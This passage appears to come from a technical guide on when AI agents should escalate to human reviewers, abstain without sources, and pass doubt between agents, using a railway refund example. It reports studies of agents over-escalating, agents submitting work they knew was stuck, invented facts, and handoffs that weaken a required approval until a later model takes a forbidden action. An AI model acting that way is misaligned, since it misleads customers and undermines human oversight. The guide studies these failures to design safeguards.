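| Opening year of a station, from an old leaflet | 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Abstain |
| Group day ticket deadline, no source | – | Not allowed | 30 | 8 | Ask a person |

In the last row, the citation requirement rules out a guess, however likely it is to be right, before the software compares any costs. For an answer with a source, *p* is below 1 because the page may be outdated or the agent may have misread it.

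Reviewers also make mistakes. If the refunds team is right 95% of the time, asking costs 8 + 5 = 13, and the threshold for answering drops to 87%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a small model that can defer to a stronger one, and finds that the gains depend on how well the small model estimates its own chances of success.

By default, models differ widely in how accurate their predictions must be before they act instead of escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate their predictions were likely to be on tasks such as loan approval, then found the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to act or escalate. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. When they told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and allowed it more reasoning, its share of correct decisions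 rose from 64.7% to 87.1%.

Fine-tuning raised another model's score to essentially 100%, but only when the prompt contained the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made figures up and its score fell to about 84%. Software can do the comparison, which is simple arithmetic, but a reliable estimate of *p* is hard to get.

### When there are too few reviewers

The cost of 8 assumes that a reviewer is available. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of reviews multiplied by the time each takes must fit into the reviewers' available time. If the railway's agent escalates 100 questions a day and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews take 500 minutes. One employee with six hours a day can handle 72. If the railway sends all 100 anyway, each gets less time, and the reviews become more lenient and less reliable.

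The other 28 should get the next best option. For the group day ticket, the agent should abstain, because guessing is no safer when staff are short. The railway can also reduce the load by grouping identical questions. If 40 of the 100 concern group day tickets, the refunds team can settle them all with one decision, and adding that decision to the policy documents prevents the same question from being escalated again.

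Reviewing the riskiest answers first can be inefficient because some of them are hard to fix. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of ordering 720 answers, half of them wrong, when reviewers could check only 144. One method ranked answers by risk alone, and the other multiplied risk by how easily someone could correct that type of error and by how serious it was. Nearly all the answers each method selected were wrong, but the first selection contained about 43 errors that reviewers could correct with the available evidence, and the second contained about 102.

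That advantage partly reflects the scoring, which gave credit only for errors that the evidence at hand could repair. In one run, the second method sent a reviewer none of the 60 "scope distortions", the kind of error an agent makes when it applies the single-ticket rule to a group day ticket. The railway's staff can look up or decide a rule that isn't in the documents, so the railway's ranking should count how much a review saves compared with the next best option. For the two pages that disagree, the saving is 30 − 8 = 22.

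Escalating the answers that look most uncertain can miss most of the confidently wrong ones. In a test on financial questions, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sent the 20% of answers with the most visible uncertainty to reviewers. This caught only 7% to 25% of the confidently wrong answers, when choosing at random would catch 20%. Using signals from inside the model caught 26% to 40%, but companies that rent a model usually can't see those signals. Some of the reviewers' time should therefore go to a random sample of answers that the agent didn't escalate.

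### Setting the threshold from test data

An agent's confidence score of 0.92 rarely means a 92% chance of being right, so the railway has to check how often its agent's answers are right at a given score. It can then describe the agent's performance by *coverage*, the share of questions the agent answers, and *selective risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it should lower risk too, but only if low-scoring answers are more likely to be wrong. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, report that abstaining on low-confidence cases often halved the error rate on scientific claims and questions. But when six models skipped the least certain 20% of cases, the error rate on scientific claims fell only from about 60% to 50%, so the larger reductions must have come at lower coverage. On medical questions, the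 error rate rose slightly for all six models.

A method called selective risk control sets the threshold with a guarantee. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model, prompt, documents and list of candidate thresholds. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) requires this before anyone looks at the test results, because adjusting them afterwards would invalidate the guarantee.
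2. Collect real questions that nobody used in building the agent, and have people establish the right answers.
3. For each threshold, count the answers *m* and the wrong ones *k*. A lucky guess without a source should count as wrong.
4. Calculate an upper limit *U* on the true error rate. If δ is the accepted chance that any limit is too low and there are *T* thresholds, the Clopper–Pearson formula sets *U* to the 1 − δ/*T* quantile of a Beta(*k* + 1, *m* − *k*) distribution.
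5. Keep the thresholds whose limit is within the target, and choose the one that answers the most questions.

Suppose the railway tests 500 questions, accepts an error rate of at most 5%, and sets δ to 5%. With five candidate thresholds, each limit uses 1%:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 420 | 20 | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 350 | 10 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
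| 0.95 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| 0.98 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0.0% | 4.5% |

The railway should choose 0.95. The observed error rates at 0.80 and 0.90 are also below 5%, but 500 questions are too few to rule out a true rate above 5%. Even 100 answers without an error guarantee only that the true rate is at most 4.5%.

The guarantee covers an average over questions like those in the test. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which uses the method for classifying images, notes that it doesn't apply to individual cases or hold under arbitrary changes in the data. A new fare system would therefore require a new test. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that the average can also hide poor results on a small group of questions. If most of the test questions concern single tickets, the agent could meet the 5%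 target overall and still get most questions about group tickets wrong. The railway should check the rarer ticket types separately.

The 5% target also differs from the 92% rule, which applies to each answer. A group of answers can have an average error rate of 5% and still include some that the agent should have escalated.

### What to send the reviewer

A poor escalation message makes the reviewer start again from nothing, or invites a quick yes:

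> Customer asking about refund on group ticket. I believe the deadline is 28 days. OK to confirm?

The reviewer can't tell from this where the 28 days came from or that the documents contain no rule. The agent's guess also comes first, which matters because people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes. A better message leaves the guess out and has six parts:

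> Question: How long after travel can a customer claim a refund on a group day ticket?
>
> Searched: All current policy documents, for "refund deadline group day ticket", "party fares refund" and "group travel claim".
>
> Nearest sources: P1, "Customers may claim a refund on a single ticket within 28 days of the date of travel". P2 covers season tickets.
>
> Missing: Neither source mentions group day tickets.
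>
> What would settle it: A written rule for this ticket type, or a decision by the refunds manager.
>
> Reply needed by: 5 p.m. tomorrow. The customer travelled 26 days ago, so if the single-ticket rule applies, she has two days left.

Retrieved passages are more useful to people checking an answer than the agent's account of those passages. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers faster with retrieved passages than with the full document, and about as accurately. They were also quick when given a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

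The customer also needs a message saying what the agent could not find, when she will hear back, and whether she can file a claim in the meantime.

### Should the agent answer from memory if it says so?

Some designers forbid answers from memory. Others allow them if they are labeled, for example with "This comes from general knowledge and I found no source for it".

The argument for letting models answer from memory is that capable models can answer many questions correctly without a source. After a "nothing found" message, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were right about 39% of the time on public facts, and a blanket ban would lose those correct answers. A user who asks what a group day ticket usually is may be better off with an answer labelled as unsourced than with no answer. A ban can also hide the practice, if the model still answers from memory and attaches a citation that happens to fit.

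The case against allowing these answers is that they were wrong more often than right, and the user can't check them. Allowing them can also change how an agent searches. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues told agents they could also answer from their own knowledge, two small models barely changed their behavior, but Qwen3-8B often stopped searching too soon. On questions where the search tool would have started working again after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real results 55% of the time.

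The label's effect depends largely on how people read it, and there is little direct evidence on that. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews experiments that highlighted doubtful passages or added phrases expressing uncertainty, and finds that only some kinds of warning helped people judge when to rely on an answer. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), naming sources raised trust more than any other feature on factual questions, but people's trust didn't always match the quality of the answer. Some ignored the extra information when they felt they knew the subject. Labelling an answer as sourceless may therefore lower readers' trust in it, as intended, but designers can't count on that effect.

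The model also applies the label unreliably. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, the larger models attached citations to nearly all their claims from memory. Software, not the model, should add the label to any sentence without a valid citation.

A ban on unsourced answers makes sense for the railway's own rules. A model can't know the company's policy with any certainty from its training, and a customer who reads "probably 28 days" may well remember only the number. Labelled answers are easier to defend for background questions, where a mistake does little harm and the user can look the answer up.

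### A gate that needs no model

The strictest way to prevent answers from memory is to call the model only when the search finds relevant passages. Software runs the search, discards the passages that fail a relevance filter, and, if none remain, sends a fixed message without passing the question to the model.

The gate works only as well as its filter. The passage on single tickets might pass the filter, and the gate would then stay open. The gate therefore needs one of the signals from "Detecting that the search found no adequate source", and it will still fail to catch passages that come close to answering the question but don't.

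Streaming weakens the gate further. Many chat services send each word to the user as the model writes it, and they can't take it back. *0005 No-answer guarantee*, a design record on the code-hosting site of the web publishing system Drupal, describes a project that lost its gate this way. The software originally searched first and called the model only if it found sources. In the newer design, the agent searches while it writes, so the first words may reach the user before the search has found a source. The software still replaces an unsourced answer with the fixed message when it sends answers whole, but when it streams, it relies on a prompt that tells the model to admit that it has no sources.

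The project considered holding back the whole answer until the search finished, but rejected this because users would face a noticeable wait and the system would get stuck on follow-up questions that the agent can properly answer from the conversation without a new search.

Neither problem is serious for the railway. A two-sentence reply takes little time to write, and the software can show "Searching the policy documents" in the meantime. It can also count passages from earlier in the conversation as sources if they keep their identifiers. A company that needs to stream long reports could run the first search as a separate step, or check and release the text one paragraph at a time.

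### How escalation fails

#### Too many escalations

An overcautious agent fills the queue with questions it could have answered. The clearest sign is that reviewers keep replying with passages the agent had already retrieved, which makes those escalations false refusals. Agents also ask about things that don't matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar facts that wouldn't.

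#### Reviewers who approve without reading

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% approved more and 35% approved less. The increase in approvals could reflect better code, but reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests habit. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of human oversight.

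Frequent requests for approval can lead users to turn them off, and uninformative requests make this problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the action would do.

Falling review times and long runs of approvals are warning signs. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers, auditing those runs, and showing reviewers how their approval rate compares with the defects found later. The railway could occasionally insert a case whose right answer it knows, such as a draft that applies the single-ticket rule to a group day ticket, and count how many reviewers notice.

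#### Agents that avoid escalating

Silence from an agent is harder to interpret, because an empty queue could mean that the documents are complete. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how often agents ask when they need to. They took programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential details in each. Many of these gaps came to light only once the agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about a real gap. The table gives the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts:

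| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, all details given | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The agents could do the work and had a way to get the missing details, but they mostly filled the gaps with assumptions. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 sometimes did, and in 45% of one class of its failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Newer models have since replaced all four.

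Trinh and colleagues score agents with a measure that penalises both silence and excessive questions. If precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, then

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask relevant questions and cover more of the gaps improved both its questions and its results. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

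The railway can calculate the same score for escalations by rerunning its test with the answers removed from the documents. An agent that rarely escalates in daily use, but does so reliably when the tester has deleted the rule, probably has good documents. If it doesn't escalate in either case, it is guessing.

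## How a supervisor agent turns a guess into a confident answer

The safeguards so far assume that the agent writing the reply can find out that evidence is missing. A supervisor agent sees only what the other agents pass on, and they can pass on a guess without anything to show that it is one.

### How "probably 30 days" becomes company policy

Suppose the railway splits the refund question among several components. A search agent looks through the policy documents, a research agent turns the results into notes, and software stores the main facts in a case record. The supervisor reads the record and replies to the customer. The search agent finds no rule for group day tickets, but it adds a guess of 30 days from memory because that deadline is common at other companies.

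| Component | What it passes on | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent | "No rule found for group day tickets. Probably 30 days." | Nothing yet, but the guess has no source |
| Research agent | "Refund deadline, group day ticket: 30 days" | The word "probably" and the failed search |
| Case record | Refund deadline in days: 30 | Who supplied the number, and any room for a comment |
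| Supervisor | "Under our refund policy, you have 30 days from the date of travel." | The difference between a number in a record and a rule in a document |

Each step looks like routine editing, since notes should be short and the record needs a number in that field. The supervisor adds two claims of its own, that a policy sets the deadline and that the time runs from the date of travel. The customer receives a sentence that looks just like a correct answer about a single ticket. Even a citation requirement might not prevent this error if the supervisor can cite the case record.

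A search agent that reported the failure instead of guessing would have prevented all this. "Passing evidence and doubt between agents" covers how to train one.

### How often each step happens

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested a step much like the research agent's, using mem0 and LangMem, two products that condense conversations into stored facts for agents to use later. In four test sessions, someone mentioned early on that an employee called Alice had become an administrator. She later lost that role, but the sessions didn't mention it. Both products stored the promotion as a fact every time, with nothing to show that it might be out of date.

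Kwon then gave five models a false claim about Alice's role, varied only its wording, and asked them to decide on her access requests. When the claim read "Alice's clearance is admin", every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it read "Alice is probably an admin", the two Claude models wrongly granted none and the other three granted 24% to 40%. Some other hedges had much less effect, and most models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement. Adding that the claim came from a user made no difference to three of the models and little to a fourth. These were small, artificial tests on models that are no longer the newest, but they suggest that removing "probably" can change what the next agent does.

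A required field can stop a model from expressing doubt that it would otherwise have expressed. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models the details of 20 untranscribed support calls and asked what the customers had complained about and how they felt. In free text, GPT-5.5 invented nothing. When a form required it to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, it chose one all 20 times, for example inferring "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. But in the form's free-text field for a quotation, it wrote that no quotation was available. The railway's field accepts only numbers, so it cannot hold such a comment.

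When the form allowed "insufficient evidence", GPT-5.5 used that option every time. In a similar test on social media posts with no visible replies, nine smaller open-weight models had the same option but still invented an answer in 60% to 100% of cases. The three Claude models invented nothing about the support calls. They refused to fill in the form or returned one of their own design, which could break the company's software but wouldn't mislead anyone.

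A handoff can also pass on a warning in a weaker form. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model correctly identified that an action lacked a required approval, a second wrote the handoff, and a third chose what to do. In one example, the handoff described the missing security approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the third model issued a request to send the file. After several simulated rounds of summarising, 97.2% of the restrictions had lost some of their strength or detail, and the last model chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases, compared with none when it received the original restriction directly.

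In a related test without any repair, the last model chose a forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Restoring the missing approval to the handoff lowered this only to 73.4%, while adding an explicit stop label lowered it to zero. For the railway, "deadline not confirmed" may therefore be too weak, and the note should also include "do not give the customer a deadline".

Sun and colleagues designed their handoffs to stress-test restrictions, and their instructions let the last model proceed when there was only a caveat. Their rates therefore don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) comes closer to measuring that by letting two small open-weight models work normally and write summaries for their successors. Depending on the model, 1.2% or 2.4% of summaries contained a restriction that the record didn't support, and 0.1% or 1.3% contained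 an unsupported permission. Two AI readers confirmed each case, but they read only the summaries that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

These errors are uncommon, but some have consequences. Replacing the false permissions with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, while replacing the false restrictions had no clear effect in the main planned test. Chu counted only permissions and restrictions, not smaller changes such as a dropped "probably", which may well be more common.

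### Why the supervisor can't see the doubt

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, explain why a later agent can't recover doubt that a handoff has removed. Before an agent writes an answer, it may give some probability to several possible answers, but it passes on only one. Two agents with very different degrees of doubt can therefore pass on the same thing. Their example concerns the choice of a search query, and the table applies their numbers to the refund deadline:

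| | 30 days | 28 days | 14 days | What the agent passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 3% | 2% | "30 days" |
| Agent B | 36% | 34% | 30% | "30 days" |

If π stands for an agent's probabilities and Φ for the step that turns them into a single output, then

$$\pi_A \neq \pi_B \qquad\text{but}\qquad \Phi(\pi_A) = \Phi(\pi_B) = \text{“30 days”}$$

They measure the lost doubt by entropy, which is zero when an agent is certain and grows as its probabilities become more even:

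$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

With natural logarithms, this gives 0.23 for agent A and 1.10 for agent B, which is almost the maximum for three options. The output "30 days" has an entropy of zero in both cases. Any method that judges reliability from those two words alone must give both agents the same score. Shi and colleagues call the result *confidence laundering*, because an unreliable decision now looks reliable.

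Developers often have a supervisor call another agent as if it were a tool. This can make the problem worse, because software usually treats a tool's output as an observation. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) gives the example of an "expert" tool that is itself a language model. The tool returns "Pneumonia, prescribe amoxicillin" as a hypothesis with 65% confidence, and the system records this as an observation and can now state it as fact. In the same way, the railway's supervisor may treat the search agent's guess as something the search found.

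The mathematical argument applies only when the supervisor sees just the output. If it can search the policy documents itself, it can discover that they contain no rule, whether or not the search agent had doubts. Reporting confidence accurately can also mislead the supervisor. Agent A could be 95% sure of "30 days" from memory alone, and reporting that number would encourage the supervisor to trust the claim even though no source supports it. A handoff therefore needs to include the source of a claim as well as the agent's doubts about it.

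#### Testing what carries the doubt

Shi and colleagues tested which kinds of handoff let a later component detect the first agent's uncertainty. The first agent was Qwen-1.5B, a very small model with about 1.5 billion parameters. It answered HotpotQA questions by searching the web. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered each question 20 times.
2. The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning. If the answers fell into many groups, they counted the model as uncertain about that question.
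3. They passed on the answer alone, or added a confidence score, a written description of the uncertainty or the model's hidden state, which is the set of numbers it computes internally.
4. A predictor used what it received to judge whether the model had been uncertain.

| What the handoff contained | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and confidence score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
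| Answer and written description | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The AUROC figures, where 0.5 is chance, are more informative than the accuracy figures. Under the strict threshold the researchers report, the model was uncertain about 79% of the questions. If the predictor's test used the same threshold, always answering "uncertain" would have been right 79% of the time, the same accuracy the predictor achieved using the written description.

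The test used a small model because its certainty varies from question to question, whereas a stronger model might give consistent answers to most of them. That choice makes it hard to know whether the results hold for current models, which can give the same wrong answer every time. The test measured whether a predictor could detect uncertainty, not whether the final answers improved. In a separate comparison across several models, an uncertainty signal consistently made the next component less overconfident.

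Shi and colleagues favour passing on the hidden state, but they acknowledge that this requires access to the model's internals and agents that can read each other's states, and that people can't easily interpret the hidden state. They accept that scores and written explanations work well when the risk is simple or easy to describe, and that a later agent should often check for itself. They don't claim one method is best everywhere. For the railway, "no rule found" is easy to put in writing, and a written note also works with models the railway rents from another company.

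### Tracing errors in three research systems

Hirsch and colleagues studied where such errors begin in three working systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which in May 2026 ranked first, second and third among open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench. In each system, searchers collect and condense web pages, researchers write notes, and a supervisor, which the paper calls the *orchestrator*, produces the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the report before the orchestrator edits it.

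The method tests each agent against the material it received, and not against the whole web. For a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, the trace works backwards:

1. Find the passages in the orchestrator's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the orchestrator made the error.
2. Remove the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the orchestrator relied on unsourced material.
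3. Check whether the sentence carries the citations of the passages it depends on. If it doesn't, the orchestrator lost them.
4. If the sentence passes all these tests, move to the agent that wrote the supporting passages and repeat the process, until an agent fails or the trace reaches a web page.

This produces four types of error:

| Error | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something its input doesn't fully support | An orchestrator added points about a Japanese food-safety study that weren't in its input. |
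| Uncited input reliance | Used input that had no citation | An orchestrator repeated a claim about interpreting financial models from an unsourced research note and attached a journal article. |
| Uncited output | Dropped the citation | An orchestrator paraphrased a note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter without citing the letter. |
| Insufficient citations | Kept only some of the citations it needed | A researcher cited PwC's announcement of a $1 billion investment, but took the figure "0.5% of annual fee income" from other sources. |

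A hallucination in this sense can still be true. The page cited for the food-safety study discussed some of the added points, so the orchestrator may have known them from training.

In the refund example, tracing the error would lead first to the supervisor. If the supervisor writes "Under our refund policy, you have 30 days", it has hallucinated the reference to policy, because nothing in the case record supports it. If it writes only "The deadline is 30 days", it has relied on uncited input. Under this method, each agent is responsible for refusing material without a source, even if another agent wrote it.

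#### Which agents made the errors

Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each of 20 questions. The first six rows give the share of sampled items with an error:

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, excerpts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Planner | 22.0% | none | none |
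| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Final-report errors that began at the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |

Agents made fewer errors when they worked from one page at a time. AI-Q's search summaries, which combined several pages, had a far higher error rate than the other systems' summaries, which each covered a single page. The systems also used different models to write the summaries, so combining pages may not explain the whole difference.

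In AI-Q, the researcher made errors more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but only 14.8% of the errors in the final report began with the researcher. Many of the researcher's sentences are left out of the report, whereas the orchestrator writes the final text, so all its mistakes there remain. Out of 100 sentences in the report that need a citation, about 41 lack support. If each has one error, about 35 of those errors began with the orchestrator and 6 with the researcher. The orchestrator's own error rate of 30.9% would produce about 31 errors, which is close to 35.

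The order of the trace also increases the share of unsupported sentences attributed to the orchestrator. The trace starts with the final report and stops at the first agent that fails. If a researcher invents a deadline and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the trace attributes the sentence only to the orchestrator. Correcting the orchestrator's mistake would leave the invented deadline in place, so better orchestrators wouldn't necessarily eliminate all of the 84.7%.

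The researchers compared the automatic checker with people on some sentences, and the two chose the same supporting passages 75% of the time. An error traced through two or three agents is therefore less certain than one found at the orchestrator.

#### Error types and model strength

In AI-Q's final reports, about 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the other 70% concerned citations. Hallucinations made up 31% of all errors in those reports. In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, partly because its reports sometimes cited internal notes that readers can't open. In TrajectoryKit, hallucinations made up 95% of final-report errors. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality.

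The difference may come from the models. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B as its researcher. In the sampled sentences, hallucinations made up 31% of the orchestrator's errors and 79% of the researcher's. MS-Agent had a similar pattern, with GPT-5 as its orchestrator and smaller versions in the other roles. TrajectoryKit used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout, and hallucinations made up most of the errors at every stage.

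This link between error type and model strength is observational. Hirsch and colleagues didn't swap the models within one system, and an orchestrator's work also differs from a researcher's. To separate the effect of model strength from the effect of the role, someone would have to run the system with the same model in every role.

#### When the supervisor copies an error faithfully

Some errors reached the final report even though the orchestrator had followed its input correctly. In one AI-Q run, a search summary contained a made-up commitment by the US Space Force to put tracking data into shared databases. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the links that came with the summary. The orchestrator then repeated it with links to real articles that contained no such commitment.

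In another run, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling cloud servers, including commands that aren't in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator turned this into a general sentence about "scheduled bounds", which made the invention harder to notice. In a third case, a researcher found real figures on pension funds' infrastructure investments in other documents but cited only an OECD report that doesn't contain them. The orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation.

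If the railway's research agent had attached the single-ticket passage to its note about 30 days, the supervisor could have made the same mistake. The supervisor's sentence would match the note and cite the same passage. Only someone who opened the passage would find that it gives 28 days, and for a different ticket.

### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately, on 50 questions. The first replaced the researchers' notes to the orchestrator with excerpts from the pages the researchers cited, because excerpts had the lowest error rate in the system. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

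| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Excerpts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Each change raised citation recall by about five percentage points without a meaningful loss of quality. But the recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so some or all of each gain could be due to chance. The comparison is probably more precise than that because the same questions were used each time, though the paper gives no standard error for the difference. The researchers also didn't test both changes together.

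The second repair comes close to a proper test of the citation requirement, because it changes only an instruction. But AI-Q already cited its sources, so the result shows the effect of a stricter rule, not of asking for citations in the first place. The instruction mainly affected missing citations. In the breakdown of errors, the orchestrator's uncited sentences fell from 48% to 13%. Other citation errors made up a larger share than before, so the orchestrator may have started adding citations that only partly supported its claims.

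The orchestrator's share of final-report errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The orchestrator's errors may have hidden some of the researcher's, although the researcher's share would also rise if the orchestrator made fewer errors.

Both repairs would help with the group day ticket. With excerpts in place of notes, the supervisor would receive the passages on single and season tickets but not "30 days". With the instruction, it would receive "30 days" without a citation and should leave it out. The excerpts seem safer, because the instruction fails if another agent has attached a citation that doesn't support the claim. But they take up more of the supervisor's input, and in a long report the supervisor would have to combine many pages itself.

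### Withheld information and weak checks

Older evidence suggests that poor checking causes more failures than agents withholding information. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. Withheld information made up only about 0.85% of failures. In one example, a phone agent didn't pass on information its supervisor needed, and the supervisor didn't ask for it.

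Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2% of failures, and incorrect checks another 9.1%. Agents assigned to check the work often did so superficially, for example by confirming that a program compiled without testing whether it worked correctly. Adding a check against the overall goal improved results by 15.6%. These runs used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

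The low figure for withheld information may leave out cases where doubt was lost in a handoff, because these can be classified as other kinds of failure. The railway's search agent passed on its doubt, but the research agent removed it while condensing the message. Someone reading the record of that run might classify the failure as a weak check, since nobody compared the number with a document. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies a similar case this way. In a chain of agents estimating a probability, the later ones committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

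A final check at the railway could fail in the same way. If it tests only whether the reply is polite, answers the question and matches the case record, "you have 30 days" will pass. The check has to require the passage that sets the deadline, and block the reply if there isn't one.

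## How agreement among peer agents hides a missing source

In a swarm architecture, peer agents read a shared log or one another's messages, so an agent's claim can come back to it in another agent's words. If the claim never had a source, the agent can mistake the repetition for confirmation. A supervisor agent can also lose track of where a claim came from, but the claims it receives mostly don't return to the agents that made them.

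Suppose three peer agents at the railway share a log:

1. The search agent finds no rule for group day tickets and writes "Group day ticket: probably 28 days, like single tickets".
2. The drafting agent reads the log and writes a reply that gives the customer 28 days.
3. The checking agent compares the reply with the log, sees that they match and writes "28 days confirmed".
4. The search agent reads this entry and deletes the word "probably".

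All three agents now agree on 28 days, though none has seen a document that gives a deadline for group day tickets. The doubt has disappeared, as in confidence laundering, but here two other agents also appear to confirm the claim.

### How a group comes to share a false claim

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the stages of this process. An *atomic falsehood* is a single claim that is incorrect by the standard of the task, either because it contradicts the facts or because the task requires support that the agent's evidence doesn't provide. By this definition, "group day tickets have a 28-day deadline" is an atomic falsehood even if the railway does apply 28 days.

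An agent *adopts* the falsehood when it states the claim or relies on it, for example by telling a customer who travelled 26 days ago that she has two days left. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*, the average across *n* agents is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t)$$

The group reaches *false consensus* when *S*(*t*) passes a chosen threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds.

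To model the spread, Xie, Zhu and colleagues use two numbers. β is the chance that one peer's message passes the claim on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them passes the claim on. For groups where all the agents read one another, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With these values, an agent that hasn't adopted the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it in a round when one peer repeats it, 60% when two do and 75% when three do. Once it has adopted the claim, its chance of dropping it is 2.5%.

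In the model, each repetition of a claim is another chance to persuade an agent, even if every peer got the claim from the same guess. The model closely matches the observed runs, but the researchers chose β and δ to fit those runs, so the match doesn't show that the model can predict how a new system will behave.

### What agreement is worth

Agreement is good evidence when agents reach their answers separately. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the 28-day rule covers group day tickets, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

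$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4\%$$

All three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.343}{0.343 + 0.027} = 92.7\%$$

If two of the agents simply repeat the other's answer, all three always agree but are right only 70% of the time, no more often than one agent alone. The table adds a case in which they copy on half the questions:

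| How the agents answer | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37.0% | 92.7% |
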